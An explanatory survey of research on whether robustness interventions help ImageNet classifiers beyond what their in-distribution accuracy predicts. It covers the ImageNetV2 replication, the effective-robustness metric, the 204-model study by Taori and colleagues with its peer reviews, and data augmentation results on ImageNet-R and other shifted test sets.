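# Large-scale tests of whether robustness methods help image classifiers beyond what their accuracy predicts

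## Accuracy on two test sets and the line between them

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that gives each photograph one label from a fixed list. Its accuracy is the share of photographs in a test set, kept apart from the training data, for which its label matches the recorded one. This accuracy carries over to new photographs only as far as they resemble the test set, and it usually falls when they come from other people, years or places. Researchers have proposed many methods, called robustness interventions, for limiting this fall. These methods change the training data, the loss function (the quantity that training is meant to reduce) or the network's architecture.

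A classifier that gets better at the original task usually gets better on the unfamiliar photographs too, which makes it hard to tell whether an intervention improved robustness itself. To separate the two effects, researchers have run hundreds of models on pairs of test sets and compared their accuracy on each. For ImageNet models, the relation between the two accuracies is often close to a straight line. An intervention then counts as improving robustness only if it raises a model's accuracy on the unfamiliar photographs above that line.

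### ImageNet and distribution shift

Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a database of more than 14 million images in almost 22,000 classes. Its makers took the class names from WordNet, a hierarchy of English words and their meanings, and entered them into image search engines. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to confirm that each image matched its class. "ImageNet" usually means the subset released for a 2012 competition, which has 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images in 1,000 classes. The team never published the test labels, so most papers report accuracy on the validation set.

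That figure serves as the in-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on held-out images from the same source as the training data. The sources actually differ somewhat. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) point out in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that the training images came from several search engines, while almost all the validation images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

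A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested or used on. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds. A natural shift involves only unmodified images, such as photographs that other people collected in other places. A synthetic shift comes from altering existing images by adding noise, blur, artificial snow or an adversarial perturbation, which is a small change to the pixels chosen to make the model misclassify the image.

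Most research on robustness has used synthetic shifts, which are convenient because anyone can apply the same blur at the same strength to any picture. Natural shifts can't be specified this way, because nobody can write down everything that separates one source of photographs from another in composition, lighting or choice of object. But classifiers encounter natural shifts in actual use, so it is important to know whether success on synthetic shifts carries over to them.

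### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

Recht and colleagues had a different worry, that some of the reported progress might hold only for the 50,000 validation images researchers had tuned their models against for most of a decade. A new test set from the same source would show whether it did, but none existed. The team therefore repeated the original collection procedure as closely as it could and named the result ImageNetV2.

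The team searched Flickr for each class name, at first among photographs from the year after the 2012 release. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" order might depend on a model trained on ImageNet. This gave 208,145 candidates. Mechanical Turk workers saw grids of 48 images for a given class and selected the ones that belonged. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. Each grid also included at least six original validation images, so the team could estimate the distribution of selection frequencies for the old images in each class. They drew ten new images per class, 10,000 in all, to match that distribution. The new images had an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the old ones. Finally, the team removed near-duplicates and reviewed every image by hand, in 33 rounds, before running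 any model on the finished set.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The table lists six of the models, from recent networks to AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and Fisher vectors, a method from before such networks became standard.

| Model | ImageNet validation (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | Drop (points) | Rank, old set → new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
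| NASNet (large) | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4 → 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
| VGG-19 (batch norm) | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 43 → 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 65 → 65 |

The ranking hardly moved. Across the convolutional networks, Recht and colleagues could summarise the relation as

acc_new = 1.11 · acc_orig − 20.2,

in percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.07 to 1.19 for the slope.

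A slope above 1 is evidence against the overfitting theory. If years of tuning had fitted models to the old validation images, the later models, with the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most accuracy on the new images, but they lost slightly less than earlier models. A second check also counts against overfitting. Recht and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50, a standard mid-sized network, five times, each time holding out a different block of 50,000 training images as the test set. Top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses) stayed between 92.55% and 92.62%, close to the 92.5% on the original validation set and well above the 84.7% on ImageNetV2. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder, but conceded that their test would not detect overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount.

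How much harder the new test set is depends on seemingly minor details of how its images were selected. They built two easier versions from the same pool of candidates. When they kept only images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2. When they took the ten most often selected images per class, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set.

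Later work offers other explanations for part of the drop. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) remeasured the selection frequencies and corrected for a statistical bias in the matching step, which left only 3.6 (± 1.5) points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. Many photographs also contain several objects with a valid ImageNet label, while the benchmark accepts just one. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tested 315 models with a score that credits every valid label and found a much smaller gap between the two sets. They cite an earlier hand count that found such images made up 30.0% of the old set and 34.4% of the new one. Some labels are also wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) puts the share at 11.1% for the ImageNet validation set, based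 on a recent human relabelling, and reports that 67% of the ImageNetV2 images misclassified by all 66 classifiers are mislabelled.

However, Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people scored about equally well on the two sets, which suggests that the models have a real weakness that people do not share. With evidence on both sides, the size of the drop is a poor basis for conclusions.

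The line has held up better. All three versions of the new test set gave a good linear fit, as did the first draft of ImageNetV2, before anyone reviewed it by hand. Label problems also affect comparisons between models less than they affect absolute scores, because every model is tested on the same images and labels. They can still matter, since Anzaku and colleagues found that models differ considerably in how well they rank several correct labels. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) later fitted a line to the accuracies of 219 ImageNet models and found that in-distribution accuracy accounted for 99.6% of the variance on ImageNetV2, after they rescaled both axes as described below.

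Recht and colleagues also had an early hint of what this regularity means for robustness methods. They tested one adversarially trained model on their rebuilt test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten classes. Adversarial training perturbs inputs, within a small size limit, to raise the network's loss, and trains the network on these perturbed inputs. The model's accuracies on the original and rebuilt test sets put it almost exactly on the line of the ordinary models.

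### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which one classifier scores 80% on the original test set and 75% under a shift, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is one point more accurate under the shift because it was more accurate to begin with. But its accuracy fell by 14 points and the first classifier's fell by only 5, so most people would call the first more robust.

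Comparing the drops instead does not fully solve the problem, because the drop also changes with accuracy. AlexNet lost 12.5 points on ImageNetV2 and PNASNet lost 10.7, though neither was designed for robustness. The line gives the normal drop for a model of a given accuracy. If the hypothetical pair's shifted test set were ImageNetV2, the formula above would predict 68.6% for the first model and 79.7% for the second (a slight extrapolation, since no model in the original study reached 90%). The first model would be 6.4 points above its predicted accuracy and the second 3.7 points below.

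Taori and colleagues turn this into a definition. Write acc₁(f) for the accuracy of model f on the original test set and acc₂(f) for its accuracy under the shift. Let β(x) be the accuracy under the shift that the line predicts for a model with original accuracy x. The effective robustness of f is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

the height of the model above or below the line in percentage points. They fit β only to standard models, those whose makers used nothing but the 1,000-class ImageNet training set and had no robustness aim. By construction, then, a standard model has a ρ near zero.

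Their second measure compares a model with its own former self. If f′ is what f becomes after an intervention, the relative robustness is

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

A straight line through raw percentages works over a limited range and then breaks down. The formula for ImageNetV2 predicts 18.8% for the Fisher vectors in the table, which in fact scored 24.1%, and for any model below about 18% on the original set it predicts a negative accuracy. Accuracies live between 0 and 100%, and as Miller and colleagues note, a bounded quantity can follow a straight line only for a stretch. The usual remedy is to plot a transformed accuracy. Taori and colleagues use the logit,

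logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

which is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. It is 0 at 50% and runs off to infinity at either end, so it stretches the scale where accuracies crowd against their limits. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 on this scale, and going from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, adds 0.75. Recht and colleagues used the probit, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which has nearly the same shape. On that scale one line fitted all their models, Fisher vectors included, from 21% to 83%. After fitting the line on the stretched axes, one converts its prediction back to an ordinary percentage, so that ρ stays in percentage points.

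An invented example shows the arithmetic. Let the line for some shift be

logit(acc₂) = 0.9 · logit(acc₁) − 0.5.

These coefficients don't come from a real test set. Suppose a base model scores 80% on the original images and lies exactly on the line. Since logit(0.80) is 1.386, the right-hand side is 0.9 × 1.386 − 0.5 = 0.748, which corresponds to an accuracy of 67.9%.

Suppose a robustness intervention produces a modified model that scores 76% on the original images and 65% under the shift. The line predicts 63.1% for a model at 76%, so ρ is about +1.9, and the modified model does better under the shift than its accuracy on the original images would suggest. But the base model scored 67.9% on the shifted images, so τ is about −2.9, and the base model is still the better choice for classifying them.

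The table adds two other outcomes on the same invented line.

| Invented model | acc₁ (%) | acc₂ (%) | Line predicts (%) | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80 | 67.9 | 67.9 | 0 | – |
| Above the line, but less accurate | 76 | 65.0 | 63.1 | +1.9 | −2.9 |
| More accurate, on the line | 84 | 73.0 | 73.0 | 0 | +5.1 |
| Above the line at the same accuracy | 80 | 70.0 | 67.9 | +2.1 | +2.1 |

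The 84% model has the largest gain under the shift, and a paper that reported only the shifted test set could present that gain as a large improvement in robustness. The model is a better classifier, but any other method that reached 84% should have produced the same gain. A positive τ can therefore come from an ordinary improvement in accuracy, and a method can have a positive ρ even if it makes the model worse on both test sets, as in the 76% case. Taori and colleagues therefore say that a useful intervention should make both τ and ρ positive, and only the last of the three modified models meets that standard.

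Small values of ρ are unreliable. On a test set of 10,000 images, the size of ImageNetV2, any single accuracy has a sampling error of up to about one point either way, and ordinary models scatter around the line by a similar amount. In the 204-model study by Taori and colleagues, two standard networks that were not designed for robustness, the plain ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, have ρ values of −0.77 and +1.01 on ImageNetV2. An effective robustness of half a point, reported for one model, is smaller than the difference between these two networks.

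## How the 204-model study was built

A model's effective robustness depends on which other models are used to fit the line and which photographs are used to measure the second accuracy. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, most of them already trained and released by other groups, in 213 settings. They skipped a few of the roughly 43,000 combinations of model and setting for lack of computing power. The tests produced about a billion predictions, and the team says the study is 100 times the size of earlier ones.

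### The models

The standard models range from AlexNet to a version of EfficientNet-B7 with 84.7% accuracy on the ImageNet validation set. Another 86 models use a robustness intervention. The last 30 were trained on many more than the usual 1.2 million images. Their extra images came from Instagram (a billion), Google's internal JFT collection (300 million), the YFCC collection (100 million), part of the OpenImages dataset, or the larger ImageNet database with its 21,841 classes.

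The published text gives the number of standard models as 78, which would make the total 194. An appendix that lists every model has 88 standard ones, which gives the full 204. Taori and colleagues don't explain the difference. An earlier draft has the same gap of ten, with a stated total of 196 and groups that add up to 186. The missing models are probably ten ResNet-50s that the appendix lists as standard without linking to an outside source. Eight of them were trained on only part of ImageNet, for a side experiment on training set size. Including them would hardly move the line for ImageNetV2, because models trained on less of ImageNet stayed on it in that experiment.

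The 86 models with an intervention represent far fewer than 86 methods. Grouping the entries in the appendix by method gives these counts:

| Intervention | Models |
|---|---|
| Anti-aliasing (a blur filter inside the network, applied before it reduces resolution) | 27 |
| Adversarial training or random noise, against perturbations of bounded size | 16 |
| Training on corrupted images, such as noisy, blurred or foggy ones | 14 |
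| Other augmentation that mixes, masks or distorts training images | 11 |
| AdvProp (adversarial examples as additional training images) | 9 |
| Training on rotated images | 6 |
| Training on stylised images | 3 |

Almost a third of the models in the group use one method, anti-aliasing, applied to nine networks with three filter sizes each. That these 27 models fall on the line is strong evidence about anti-aliasing and nothing else. Rotation appears only in ResNet-18, a small network.

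Deciding which models counted as standard also took some judgement. The standard group includes ten EfficientNets trained with AutoAugment or RandAugment, which choose image distortions automatically, presumably because the aim was accuracy rather than robustness. But CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another, counts as an intervention. If automatic augmentation made models more robust, including these ten EfficientNets in the standard group would raise the line and hide part of the effect. On ImageNetV2 they lie within about half a point of the line, so the choice matters little there.

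### The natural test sets

The main analysis covers seven natural shifts, drawn from five image sets. Two of these sets come from video, and each supplies a second, stricter test. An appendix adds two more sets, one of artistic renditions and one of sketches.

| Test set | Images | Classes shared with ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New Flickr photographs, collected by the original ImageNet procedure | 1,000 |
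| ObjectNet | Photographs of objects in a variety of scenes | 113 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor frames | 1,109 video stills | 30 broad classes |
| YTBB-Robust, anchor frames | 2,530 stills from YouTube videos | 24 broad classes |
| ImageNet-A | Web photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 200 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 200 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 1,000 |

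For the main analysis, Taori and colleagues chose test sets whose labels people had checked. An ideal classifier should then score about as well on the shifted images as on the original ones, and any gap should come from the model. ImageNetV2 meets this condition only roughly, given the label errors that Guo and others later counted. ObjectNet's labels have also been criticized. Taori's team cites a reanalysis by Ali Borji that found possible faults in them, but also a substantial drop in accuracy after allowing for those faults.

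Small technical differences can also affect accuracy, so the team tried to remove them. They used the version of ImageNetV2 that matches the original ImageNet's selection frequencies, saved with similar JPEG settings. They got a beta version of ObjectNet from its makers and followed the makers' instructions to trim two pixels from each side of every image.

The video sets are built from short sequences of frames that look alike to a person. Before release, human experts inspected every sequence to confirm that the object stayed in view, matched its label and wasn't very blurry. One frame in each sequence is the anchor. The anchor frames alone form an ordinary test set, which measures how well a model trained on photographs classifies stills from video. The stricter test also includes the neighbouring frames and counts the model's worst answer in each sequence.

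### The synthetic test sets

The synthetic settings cover image corruptions, stylised images and adversarial attacks. The 38 corruption types come from 20 kinds of damage, including several sorts of noise and blur, snow, frost, fog, JPEG compression and changes of brightness or contrast. Eighteen of the 20 appear twice, once "on disk" and once "in memory". The on-disk images come from ImageNet-C, a public collection of corrupted ImageNet pictures saved as JPEG files. Earlier work had found that this extra compression can change a model's accuracy considerably, so the team wrote its own in-memory versions, which corrupt each image just before the model receives it.

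Each corruption comes in five strengths, and the team averaged over them. If every corruption type was run at all five, corruptions account for 190 of the 213 settings. Most of the settings are therefore synthetic, and the study's conclusions about natural shifts are based on the nine tests described above.

The stylised test set consists of ImageNet images redrawn in the style of other pictures, which changes their textures and mostly preserves their shapes.

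The four adversarial settings use projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way of finding harmful perturbations. PGD works in small steps:

1. Compute how a small change to each pixel value would affect the model's loss on the correct label.
2. Move the pixel values slightly in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the total change now exceeds a fixed limit, shrink it back to the limit.
4. Repeat, in this study 100 times.

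Two of the settings limit the change to any single pixel value, to 0.5 or 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The other two limit the length of the whole change, the square root of the summed squares, to 0.1 or 0.5 with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a colour image 224 pixels square, a change of length 0.5 would alter each value by only about a third of one brightness level. The attacks need so much computing that the study ran them on only a tenth of the images for most models, so these accuracies have wider error bars.

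### Matching classes and fitting the line

An ImageNet model classifies images into 1,000 classes, but most of the natural test sets contain far fewer. For ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, Taori and colleagues considered only a model's scores for the classes that the test set shares with ImageNet. Choosing among fewer classes is easier, so to keep the comparison fair, they measured in-distribution accuracy with the same restricted list, using only the validation images from those classes.

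This has a large effect on the video sets, where only a few broad classes remain. Nearly all the models in the plots score above 93% on the matching ImageNet images, but only about 50% to 90% on the anchor frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 45% to 70% on those of YTBB-Robust. The logit scale is essential here because so many models score near the upper limit. As a check, the team also plotted the results against accuracy on the full validation set, and the conclusions stayed the same.

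The team left out the models with interventions when fitting the line. Including them would have let models using an effective method pull the line towards them, making the method's effect look smaller. The team chose the logit because it gave the best linear fit in practice, but they had no theoretical reason to prefer it.

Taori and colleagues measure how well the line fits by r², the share of the variance in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. They report 1.00 (after rounding) for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet, 0.95 for the anchor frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.83 for those of YTBB-Robust. They suggest that the fit is poorer on YTBB-Robust because its categories don't correspond well to ImageNet's and because both video sets are small.

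Each accuracy in the plots has a 99.5% Clopper–Pearson confidence interval, which is computed directly from the binomial distribution. At typical accuracies, the interval extends about 1.3 points either way for the 10,000 images of ImageNetV2, 2.7 points for the YTBB-Robust anchors and 3.7 points for the ImageNet-Vid-Robust anchors. An effective robustness of two points is therefore a fairly clear result on ImageNetV2 but could be due to chance on the video sets.

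To estimate the line's uncertainty, the team refitted it 1,000 times, each time to a new random sample of the standard models, with repeats allowed. The shaded band around the line in their plots contains 95% of the results. This method treats the models as independent, but many are closely related, such as the eight VGG networks, so the band is probably somewhat too narrow.

Some of the published figures also contain small errors, which the team corrected in its data in 2021. One bug made in-distribution accuracy on the ObjectNet classes about one point too low. This should matter little for effective robustness, because the bug lowered the models' scores together and the line moved with them. Another bug produced erratic YTBB-Robust scores for some models, which is a further reason for caution about individual results on that test.

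### The bend in the ImageNet-A plot

No single line fits the ImageNet-A scores. Models less accurate than a ResNet-50 score close to 0.5%, the rate expected from random guessing among 200 classes. Above the ResNet-50's accuracy, about 76% on the full validation set, Taori and colleagues found that each additional point on ImageNet brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

The bend comes from how ImageNet-A's images were selected. Its creators downloaded many labelled photographs from Flickr, DuckDuckGo, the nature-observation site iNaturalist and other sites, ran a ResNet-50 on them, and kept only those it got wrong. Weaker networks tend to succeed on the same easy photographs as the ResNet-50, so the filter also removed nearly everything they could have got right. Stronger networks can classify some photographs that the ResNet-50 got wrong, and all of those are still in the set. Accuracy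 on ImageNet-A therefore rises quickly as networks improve beyond the ResNet-50.

If ImageNet-A had been filtered with a different network, the bend would presumably be at that network's accuracy. The selection largely explains both the low scores of early models and the rapid gains of later ones. An intervention that raises a network's accuracy from 77% to 78% on ImageNet could raise its accuracy on ImageNet-A by eight points without making it more robust.

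The team computed effective robustness here by fitting two lines, one for models less accurate than the ResNet-50 and one for models more accurate. Against this baseline, interventions applied to a ResNet-50 made little difference. The team also points to Swag, a language benchmark whose makers had filtered it in a similar way. When Swag came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, a model called BERT reached 86%. Both cases suggest that filtering against a model produces a test that is hard mainly for models like that one.

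### What the reviewers objected to

The study's first version, *When Robustness Doesn't Promote Robustness*, appeared in late 2019 with results on only ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and the ICLR conference rejected it. In 2020 the NeurIPS conference accepted the much larger study by Taori and colleagues for a spotlight talk. In one of the three published reviews, the reviewer called it a landmark study and blamed many of its weaknesses on the delay in publication, during which other groups had published closely related work. The makers of ImageNet-R, for example, had already compared their results with the rejected version. They released their images three weeks after the NeurIPS submission deadline, and Taori's team added the images to the study during the review.

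Another reviewer thought ImageNet was too narrow a basis for the study, because its carefully curated images cover only a limited range of natural variation and applications such as face recognition raise problems of their own. Taori and colleagues answered that almost all earlier work on robustness had used ImageNet, and that most methods failed even in this comparatively simple case. This is good support for the claim that these methods do little for photographs resembling ImageNet's, but not for a claim about natural shifts in general. They concede in their closing statement that they cover only a few of the possible shifts and do not evaluate bias in how datasets represent demographic groups.

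The choice of ImageNetV2 as the lead example drew a more technical objection, based on the statistical bias that Engstrom and colleagues had just described. Only about ten workers judged each image, so its measured selection frequency was a rough estimate. An image with seven votes out of ten could easily have a true frequency of 60% or 80%. Images with low true frequencies were more common among the Flickr candidates than in the ImageNet validation set, so a candidate with seven votes was more likely to have received more votes than its true frequency warranted. Matching the vote counts therefore selected new images that were harder on average than the old ones.

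Since this explained most of the drop in accuracy, the reviewer wanted ObjectNet as the main example. In reply, the team cited the experiment in which people had no such trouble with the new images. According to the published reviews of Taori and colleagues' paper, the reply changed the reviewer's view of the gap, but not the preference for ObjectNet. The reviewer noted that a 40-model study by Djolonga and colleagues had found that ObjectNet correlated least with the other benchmarks. The published paper still opens with ImageNetV2.

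Images that are harder for every model lower the whole line, so the bias does not invalidate the measurements of effective robustness. But if ImageNetV2 differs from the original mainly in difficulty, it contains little of the variation in scene or viewpoint that a robustness method might help with, and so is not a very relevant test of such methods. The results on ObjectNet therefore deserve more weight than their place in the paper suggests.

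A third objection concerned the trend line. The team had used one line for most test sets and two for ImageNet-A, and a reviewer asked what someone with a new test set should do if neither fitted. They answered that any curve would work if it fits the standard models well. In the final version, Taori and colleagues add that the expected accuracy under other shifts may follow a different trend and may depend on more than in-distribution accuracy, such as architecture. A more favourable reviewer thought a poor fit might even be a useful sign of an interesting new benchmark. Anyone who wants to report effective robustness on a new test set must therefore first run enough standard models on it to see the trend.

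The same sceptical reviewer found a gap in the definition of relative robustness. The definition works for a ResNet-50 trained with and without some augmentation, but a new architecture has no obvious earlier model to compare it with. The team's direct comparisons mostly avoid this problem because they are between variants of the ResNet-50, but it remains unsolved for new architectures.

The reviewer also objected that the paper did not discuss domain generalisation, which covers methods that train a model on several distinct sources of data, such as photographs and drawings, to improve its performance on a source it has not seen. The team's reply dealt with transfer learning, which adapts a model using examples from the new source, and the reviewer complained that this was a different problem. In the final paper, Taori and colleagues acknowledge that the study includes no method designed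 for domain generalisation. They cite a comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which ordinary training did as well as or better than eight such methods, a result similar to their own. The study also omits distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst case among data distributions close to the training data. The team knew of no ImageNet model trained this way that they could download, so the study's negative results do not extend to it.

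## Data augmentation

Data augmentation alters the training images, usually at random, so that a network trains on more varied pictures than its dataset contains. In the study by Taori and colleagues, 34 of the 86 models with a robustness intervention use some form of it. Random cropping and mirroring are standard, so even networks without a robustness intervention are trained with them. The methods below change the images far more, and several greatly raise accuracy on corrupted images. On new photographs such as those in ImageNetV2, however, networks trained with these methods mostly score about as well as their ImageNet accuracy predicts.

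### How the methods change an image

Mixup averages two training images pixel by pixel, in random proportions, and mixes their labels in the same proportions. For example, a blend of 70% dog image and 30% teapot image is labeled 70% dog and 30% teapot. CutMix pastes part of one image onto another and divides the label according to the area each image covers.

AugMix alters copies of a single image with short random sequences of simple operations, such as shifting the image sideways, reducing the number of colour levels or inverting the bright pixels, and then blends the copies with the original.

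Stylised training redraws the training photographs as paintings to change their textures, as in the stylised test set. Geirhos and colleagues proposed it in 2019 because they had found that ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture, for example on an animal's fur more than its shape.

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) introduced a more elaborate method, DeepAugment, in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. It uses two existing networks whose output is itself an image, one built to compress pictures and one to increase their resolution. The procedure has four steps:

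1. Damage the network at random, for example by zeroing or negating some of its weights or by disturbing the signals between its layers.
2. Pass a training photograph through the damaged network, which returns a strangely distorted but still recognisable picture.
3. Save the result under the original label.
4. Do this for the whole training set with both networks, and train the classifier on the two distorted copies together with the originals.

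The simplest approach is to train on the corruptions themselves. Taori and colleagues trained 13 ResNet-50s on one corruption each, at random strengths, and a fourteenth on a combination of four.

### Results on ImageNetV2

The table gives results for ResNet-50s from the study by Taori and colleagues. The last column is the average accuracy over all the synthetic corruptions.

| Training | ImageNet (%) | ρ on ImageNetV2 | Corrupted images (%) |
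|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.1 | −0.77 | 41.6 |
| Plain, second baseline | 76.1 | −0.36 | 42.1 |
| mixup | 77.5 | −0.54 | 48.2 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | −1.10 | 44.7 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | −0.53 | 50.8 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | +0.73 | 53.9 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.8 | −0.08 | 58.3 |
| Stylised and ordinary images, then ordinary only | 76.7 | −0.04 | 44.0 |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 74.6 | +0.55 | 47.9 |
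| Stylised images only | 60.2 | +1.40 | 39.4 |
| Motion blur | 67.5 | +1.49 | 38.7 |
| Defocus blur | 31.9 | +1.30 | 18.2 |

Two further plain ResNet-50s have a ρ of −0.56 and +0.31, so ρ varies by more than a point even among networks with the same architecture and no intervention. AugMix and mixup fall inside that range. CutMix falls below it, although it has the highest ImageNet accuracy in the table. The straight-line formula from Recht and colleagues suggests that the CutMix network is still about two points more accurate on ImageNetV2 than the plain one, but other networks with the same ImageNet accuracy as CutMix do slightly better there.

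DeepAugment shows the strongest evidence of an effect here. Among the augmented ResNet-50s with at least 75% accuracy on ImageNet, only DeepAugment scores above all four plain networks, beating the best of them by 0.4 points. That margin is small compared with the differences among the plain networks, and adding AugMix removes it, even though the combination does best of all on corrupted images. Taori and colleagues conclude that DeepAugment provides no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

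The networks with the highest values of ρ lose so much accuracy that they are poor choices for classifying ordinary photographs. The network trained only on stylised images would score about 48% on ImageNetV2 by the same formula, some 15 points less than a plain ResNet-50. The loss for the motion-blur network is seven or eight points.

It is also doubtful that these values reflect the augmentation at all. The three stylised networks move down towards the line as their ImageNet accuracy recovers. Two other ResNet-50s in the standard group, trained by a semi-supervised method with no robustness aim, reached only about 61% on ImageNet and have ρ values of +0.98 and +0.94. A poorly trained ResNet-50 may simply tend to be about a point above the line.

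AutoAugment may have a small real effect on the EfficientNets in the standard group. Five sizes, B1 to B5, appear both with and without it, and in all five pairs the AutoAugment version has the higher ρ on ImageNetV2, by 0.08 to 0.81 points. The consistent direction makes chance a less likely explanation, but the average gain is under half a point, while the accuracy of these networks drops by more than ten points on ImageNetV2.

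### The case made by Hendrycks and colleagues

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote their paper partly in reply to the first version of the Taori study. They tested four proposals for improving robustness: larger models, self-attention (layers that help a network relate distant parts of an image), diverse data augmentation, and pretraining on larger datasets.

Steven Basart, one of the team, restated the dispute in his 2021 doctoral thesis, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, and added three hypotheses about robustness. One is that networks generalise badly because they rely on texture. The other two, which he attributes to Taori's team, are that in-distribution accuracy entirely determines robustness to natural shifts and that interventions based on synthetic changes do not help with natural ones.

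Existing natural test sets could not settle these questions, Hendrycks and colleagues argued, because they changed many things at once. The team therefore built four datasets with more specific shifts:

- **ImageNet-R** has 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, origami, tattoos and toys. ImageNet's own annotators had instructions to exclude paintings and drawings.
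- **StreetView StoreFronts** asks for the type of business in a street photograph, from 20 options. The 200,000 training images all come from North America in 2019 and from one camera system. Each test set changes the country, the year or the camera and keeps the rest fixed.
- **DeepFashion Remixed** has 48,000 training images of clothing, and eight test sets that change the size of the garment, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint or the zoom.
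- **Real Blurry Images** has 1,000 blurred photographs from Flickr, in 100 ImageNet classes.

The results below are accuracies, except for DeepFashion Remixed. Its images can have several labels, so its score is mean average precision, here averaged over the eight shifted sets. Researchers could keep the street photographs for only 30 days at a time, which limited the tests on them.

| Network | ImageNet-R | Real Blurry Images | Storefronts in France | DeepFashion Remixed, shifted |
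|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.1 | 41.3 | 43.3 | 55.1 |
| + speckle noise | 37.9 | 43.1 | 42.6 | 55.8 |
| + stylised images | 41.5 | 43.3 | 40.7 | 57.1 |
| + AugMix | 41.1 | 45.6 | 44.6 | 57.3 |
| + DeepAugment | 42.2 | 45.8 | 40.9 | 56.3 |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 46.8 | 48.3 | – | – |
| ResNet-152 (larger, plain) | 41.3 | 45.7 | – | 57.1 |

Combining DeepAugment and AugMix raises accuracy on the renditions in ImageNet-R by 10.7 points over the plain network. On ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes, the two networks score almost the same, 92.0% with the augmentations and 92.1% without, so higher in-distribution accuracy cannot explain any of the gain.

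The evidence for AugMix alone is much weaker. It gains 5.0 points on the renditions but also raises accuracy on ordinary photographs to 92.9%. A plain ResNet-101 matches that accuracy and scores 39.3% on ImageNet-R, only 1.8 points below AugMix. A somewhat better ordinary network would therefore achieve most of the gain.

The blurred photographs also support Hendrycks and colleagues. The combined method gains seven points of accuracy on them, despite slightly lower ImageNet accuracy than the plain ResNet-50. On synthetic blur, its average error falls by 20 points, from 65% to 45%. Synthetic blur was therefore a useful guide to which methods would help, but the gains on it were larger than on real photographs. With only 1,000 photographs, each accuracy measured on them has a sampling error of about three points either way.

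Results on the other two datasets support the conclusion of Taori's team. On images from France, the plain network's error rate is 56.7%, about twice its 27.2% on the North American test set, and no augmentation changes that gap much. DeepAugment and stylised training make the network worse in both places. Images from old cameras or earlier years barely affect any network's error rate, perhaps because, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, nothing obvious in the pictures reveals the camera or year. On the clothing images, AugMix raises the shifted score by 2.2 points and the in-distribution score by 2.8. The larger ResNet-152 produces similar gains. Hendrycks and colleagues write that only in-distribution performance appears to matter in this setting.

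They conclude that augmentation helps with shifts in texture and fine image detail but not with geographic shifts, and that no method they tested helps consistently. Basart also proposes that robustness has several dimensions, so no single score can measure it. Both recommend testing ImageNet models on at least ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. But augmentation does unusually well on those two benchmarks, so a method could do well on both and still fail on photographs from other countries.

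### The reply from Taori and colleagues

Taori and colleagues tested the DeepAugment models on ImageNet-R themselves and largely confirmed the result. Relative to a line through the standard models, DeepAugment with AugMix has a ρ of 10.2 on ImageNet-R for a ResNet-50 and 11.2 for the larger ResNeXt-101. These values are among the largest in the study for models without extra training data, although some adversarially trained networks have a higher ρ but lower ordinary accuracy. Among interventions other than adversarial training, models that are more robust to corruptions also tend to be more robust to renditions.

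They did not accept the wider conclusion, because the same networks stay near the line on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Their published claim is also weaker than the hypotheses Basart attributes to them. They claimed that current interventions gave little to no improvement on the natural shifts then available, with larger training sets as the main exception. One result on ImageNet-R refutes a claim that in-distribution accuracy determines everything, but not one about most methods and most shifts.

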